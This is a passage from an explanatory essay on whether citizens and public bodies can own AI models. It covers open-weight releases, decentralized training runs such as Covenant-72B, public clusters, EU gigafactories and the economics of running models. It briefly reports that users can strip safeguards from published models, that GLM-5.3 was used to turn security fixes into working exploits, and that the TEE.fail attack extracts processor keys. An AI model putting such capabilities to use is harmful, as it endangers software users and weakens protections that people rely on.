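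Distillation requires someone to have trained a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning. The leading companies are also trying to stop others from copying their models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones, and OpenAI hides its reasoning models' raw chains of thought. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If such defenses work, open developers will have to pay for more of their own training and could fall further behind. A cooperative making a small model can more easily avoid these defenses by distilling an open model such as DeepSeek's R1, whose license explicitly allows it, though its model would then be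 limited by the best open teacher instead of the best closed one.

### Who still publishes weights, and why?

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for openness. He argued that developers want models they can modify, run privately and keep, and that openness prevents a few companies from holding all the power. He added that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little and helps it avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. The French company Mistral made a similar case in 2023, and also argued that developing models as a community is the best protection against censorship and bias. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares open models to its own effort to stop one company from controlling access to the web.

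Despite these arguments, some developers have withheld the weights of new models. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, and Epoch AI's data list the model as available only through Meta's own service. Zuckerberg had written the previous summer that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. Alibaba, whose small models are among those people most often build on, also withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max in November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon published those of Ergo.

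A cloud company such as Amazon can give a model away and earn money from hosting it. A challenger such as Moonshot can use an open model to win users abroad who would not send their data to a server in China, and to put pressure on richer rivals' prices. But these reasons to publish can disappear once a challenger becomes a leader, or once training costs more than the publicity is worth. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

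The supply of open models also comes largely from China. Mozilla reports that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. It also reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

Safety is another reason to hold weights back. AISI notes that a developer can't withdraw a published model or monitor its use, and that users can often remove its safeguards. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Epoch AI later used the model to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. AISI treats the lag between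 frontier and open models as the time defenders have to prepare. A short lag helps citizens keep up, but it also leaves less time for the protective work that Drago and Laine want done first.

### Does a lag of months matter?

In a footnote to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine ask whether richer incumbents will always be able to buy a smarter AI and "steamroll" everyone whose AI is merely powerful. They think it depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much someone gains from each further improvement. Returns can be very high in races, such as scientific discovery or financial trading. They are lower where success depends on a particular piece of information, a slow physical process, or a system too chaotic to predict. They know of no general argument that settles which case is more common.

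Raffel's case for small personal models relies on many tasks having a point at which a model is good enough, as a plumber's accounts probably do. A six-month lag then only means that the plumber gets the assistant six months later. This seems right for much ordinary work, but the standard for "good enough" can rise when competitors get better tools. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make tasks cheap once they can do them. People who own only open models might then always be able to work, but mostly in fields where prices have already fallen.

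The strongest reason to worry about a short lag is that AI may speed up AI research. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7

times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2^(4.4/2) ≈ 4.6. Open models would be no further behind on the calendar, but much further behind in what they could do. The lag itself might also grow, since the companies with the best research models could use them internally before anyone else had access. Interconnects sees one possible effect in the other direction: if such research turns out to need data from users, companies that release their models quickly could benefit most.

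## Can citizens or public bodies train and run their own models?

If companies stopped publishing weights, citizens would need another source of new models. They could pool their computers over the internet or rely on a cluster that a government or donor pays for.

### Training over the internet

The usual way to train on many chips is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every batch the groups average their updates, so that all copies stay identical. This requires a very fast network. On JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, each GPU can send about 25 gigabytes a second to other machines, according to Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, over 3,000 times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over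 the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3. Sending and receiving one 32-bit number for each of its 671 billion parameters would take

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. Training V3 took roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last more than 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each participant trains a separate copy for many steps and then sends only the total change. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵣ is participant r's copy at the end, the update is

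Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.

Each participant subtracts the average update from θ to get the next shared model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which reduces quality somewhat, but the loss was small in DiLoCo's experiments with 500 steps per round. In later methods, participants also compress each update. They send only the largest changes, heavily rounded, and carry what they left out into the next round. The loss in quality grows with the number of participants, though. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much arithmetic as a centralized run to reach the same quality.

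The largest test of this approach so far is a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates. From every block of 4,096 values they sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, that shrinks an update by a factor of

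(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146,

from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent about 94 percent of the time computing.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6 after training on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison is favorable to the newer model, since training data has improved since 2023, and Llama 2 still did better on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. The newsletter Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find a bit old-fashioned now. By the same rule of thumb as before, training it took

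6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run without permission, but each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data center GPUs. Renting those costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. This is good evidence that small data centers with different owners can train a model together over the internet, but no ordinary household could have taken part.

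Including ordinary computers requires splitting up the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each participant holds one of seven consecutive slices of the model and passes its results to someone who holds the next. Compression cuts the traffic between slices about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, at 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. That is impressive given that participants came and went throughout the run, but the training used only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

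Claims about the "largest" decentralized run can mislead, because a model with many parameters may get very little training. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. It ran on 48 GPUs in five American data centers and processed about 9,000 tokens a second. At that speed, processing Covenant-72B's training data would take almost four years.

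Reinforcement learning may suit scattered hardware better. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect produced INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to further train an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. Citizens could use the same method to improve published weights instead of training a model from scratch. But Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster.

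### Could scattered hardware reach the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training at frontier scale was probably technically feasible, but that anyone was unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. The largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five to five and a half years.

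Growth in 2026 looks slower than that. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that was among the largest decentralized runs in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest decentralized run would by now have used roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which still appears to be the largest, used less than a tenth of that.

Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how much more growth is possible. One is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and 4 percent of the estimate for Grok 4. Folding@home's work was also easier to distribute than training a model, because its computers could run their simulations separately.

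Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. They cannot train models, but they show how much equipment strangers will buy when a protocol pays them to run it. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is well above the largest runs of 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they passed that size around August 2026. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin would then be slightly behind today, and it would have to keep expanding to avoid falling further behind.

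### Tokens and control

Several crypto projects hope to repeat Bitcoin's growth by paying contributors in tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, makes a case for decentralization that does not depend on whether tokens can ever pay for a frontier training run. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten and that work without a central authority, such as better defenses against pandemics and more secure software. In a January 2025 follow-up he also considered an emergency brake that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

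Promoters sometimes exaggerate what these projects have achieved. Noda (2026), on the site of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, claimed that Covenant-72B's contributors used commodity GPUs and home internet connections. But contributors needed eight B200s, which are not commodity GPUs.

Spreading out the hardware also doesn't necessarily spread out control. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people with tokens for contributing to AI projects. A program called a validator scored the participants' updates and chose which ones to use. According to Templar Research, the validator with the largest financial stake, or the most trusted one, also kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers needed. In Agora, a single service run by the start-up Pluralis controls who may join and can exclude participants by not renewing their credentials.

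In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported that the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, had left Bittensor, calling it "decentralization theatre", and that Bittensor's token had fallen 23 percent within hours. BlockEden.xyz is a secondhand source with a commercial interest in crypto, but a message from Bittensor's co-founder, known as Const, fits its account of a break. In the message, quoted by TAO Daily, Const contrasted the previous team's slow progress with what "we" would do and promised a trillion-parameter model. The rebuilt project has since released Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has a hundredth as many parameters.

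People kept access to Covenant-72B despite the dispute because its developers had published the weights under a license that lets people keep and modify them. Some projects would give up that protection. In Agora's design, no participant ever holds the whole model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes how to train and run a model without anyone assembling the full weights. Contributors could then charge for access and share the income, which would give them a reason to contribute. They would own the model together, but none of them could run it if the network shut down.

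### Public clusters

Public bodies can avoid the problem of slow connections by using supercomputers they already have. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times Covenant-72B's compute. If a rented chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that training run would cost about $10 million, not counting staff and experiments. Many cities could afford that. The Swiss institutions control the project, but they published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so others can continue the work without them.

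Apertus performs roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used slightly less compute to train Kimi K2.5, which came out four months after Apertus, yet Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot used a mixture of experts and trained its model much more heavily on reasoning and agent tasks. The Swiss team also left websites out of its training data if their owners had objected to AI training. For a public project of this size, expertise and data may be harder to get than chips.

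EUROPA, a group made up of the company Domyn and two German research institutes, is attempting a larger project on JUPITER. The European Commission selected it to build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Simpson reports that engineers raised the training speed of a 952-billion-parameter model from 90 to about 1,300 tokens a second per GPU. At that speed, a group of 384 GPUs would need almost a year to process 15 trillion tokens. Several groups working in parallel could shorten that, but hundreds of other projects share the machine. EUROPA has so far demonstrated its training speed but has not yet shown how well a finished model performs.

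Philanthropy can support similar work. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a run on GPUs donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by December 1, 2026. This would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's compute. The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, but its next model may depend on another donation.

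The EU's planned AI gigafactories are much bigger, but citizens would control less of them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. If each chip equaled 2.5 H100s, all seven sites together would have the equivalent of at least 1.5 million H100s, about what xAI's Colossus 2 already has. The plan calls for €30 billion, about a third of it from governments. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm so far, and member states are supposed to match it.

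Private consortia would build and run the EU's AI gigafactories. Governments would commit in advance to buying computing time, with the EU's share capped at 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The big American cloud companies could become major customers, and the sovereignty conditions might not cover the services they offer from the sites. The chips would also come from America, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Public bodies would gain useful guaranteed access to computing time, but they would not own the sites.

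The Commission moved the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no offers (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026), and then to December 30 (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026). Winners would have up to 18 months from signing to begin operating, so some sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

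### Why running a model is cheaper in bulk

Running a model has economies of scale too, mainly because chips spend so much time reading memory. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read all the weights that the token uses. Take a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The weights take up 30 gigabytes, so a chip that reads one terabyte a second can produce at most

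1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 tokens a second.

Each time a server reads the model's weights, it can produce a token for every user at once. With 20 users, it produces about 670 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets 33. Total output keeps rising with the number of users until the chip can't do the arithmetic any faster. Each token takes about 60 billion operations, so a chip capable of 200 trillion operations a second can produce about 3,300 tokens a second, enough for 100 users at that speed.

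A $3,000 computer with such a chip, used to generate text for an hour a day over four years, would produce about 170 million tokens at roughly $17 per million before electricity. If the same machine served 100 people at once around the clock, it would produce 2,400 times as many tokens at less than one cent per million.

Real servers do worse than this calculation suggests, because it leaves out the time it takes to read prompts and the memory that each conversation needs, which the chip must read separately for every user. Demand also falls at night. A household can gain some of the same efficiency by running several AI agents at once, since they can share each reading of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token needs only a few of the experts, which makes a home machine faster, but the machine still has to hold all of them. A server running such a model needs more users before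 their tokens often share an expert.

These savings mostly stop growing once a server is busy. A company with 100 million users can negotiate better prices for chips and power, but it can't share a single read of the model's weights among all of them. The minimum efficient scale is therefore far smaller for running a model than for training one.

### Owning, sharing and renting

Home hardware gives people the most independence. The $3,000 computer above can run a small model for $750 a year plus electricity. Many households could afford that, even though each token costs far more than on a busy server. The higher cost per token matters more if success depends on running thousands of agents at once. Larger models also need much more memory. NVIDIA (2026) promotes linking eight of its small DGX Spark computers to run what it calls frontier-class models. Together they have about one terabyte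 of memory, barely enough for Inkling at one byte per parameter. At their launch price of about $4,000 each, the eight would cost about $32,000, which a small business might pay but few families would.

A cooperative could share the cost. Eight B200s have enough memory for Inkling, and at $50 an hour they cost $438,000 a year to rent. Split among 2,000 members, that is $219 each a year, about as much as a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, though staff would add to the bill. The eight GPUs might serve all the members if only about one in 20 used them at a time, but not if everyone kept agents running all day. The cooperative would choose the model and the rules, and it could take the model's weights to another provider if the first raised prices. Members would have to trust whoever ran the server with their private data.

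Confidential computing, which Drago and Laine propose as a stopgap, reduces the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. A user's device checks the record against a version that outside experts have inspected, and sends private data only if the two match. Users still have to trust the chipmaker and the design. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. Confidential computing also protects privacy much better than access, because the operator can still switch the machine off.

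The cheapest option is to own the data and rent the model. A plumber could keep years of quotes, invoices and customer messages, and let a company's model use them only under contract. Storing the records costs almost nothing at any scale. If the provider raised its prices or withdrew the model, the plumber could use the same records to adapt another one. The plumber couldn't move a fine-tuned version that exists only on the provider's servers, and even a downloadable one may work only with that provider's model. People who rent also depend on somebody continuing to offer a good model at a fair price. One plumber has little power to negotiate terms, but a trade association with the records of 10,000 plumbers might have some.
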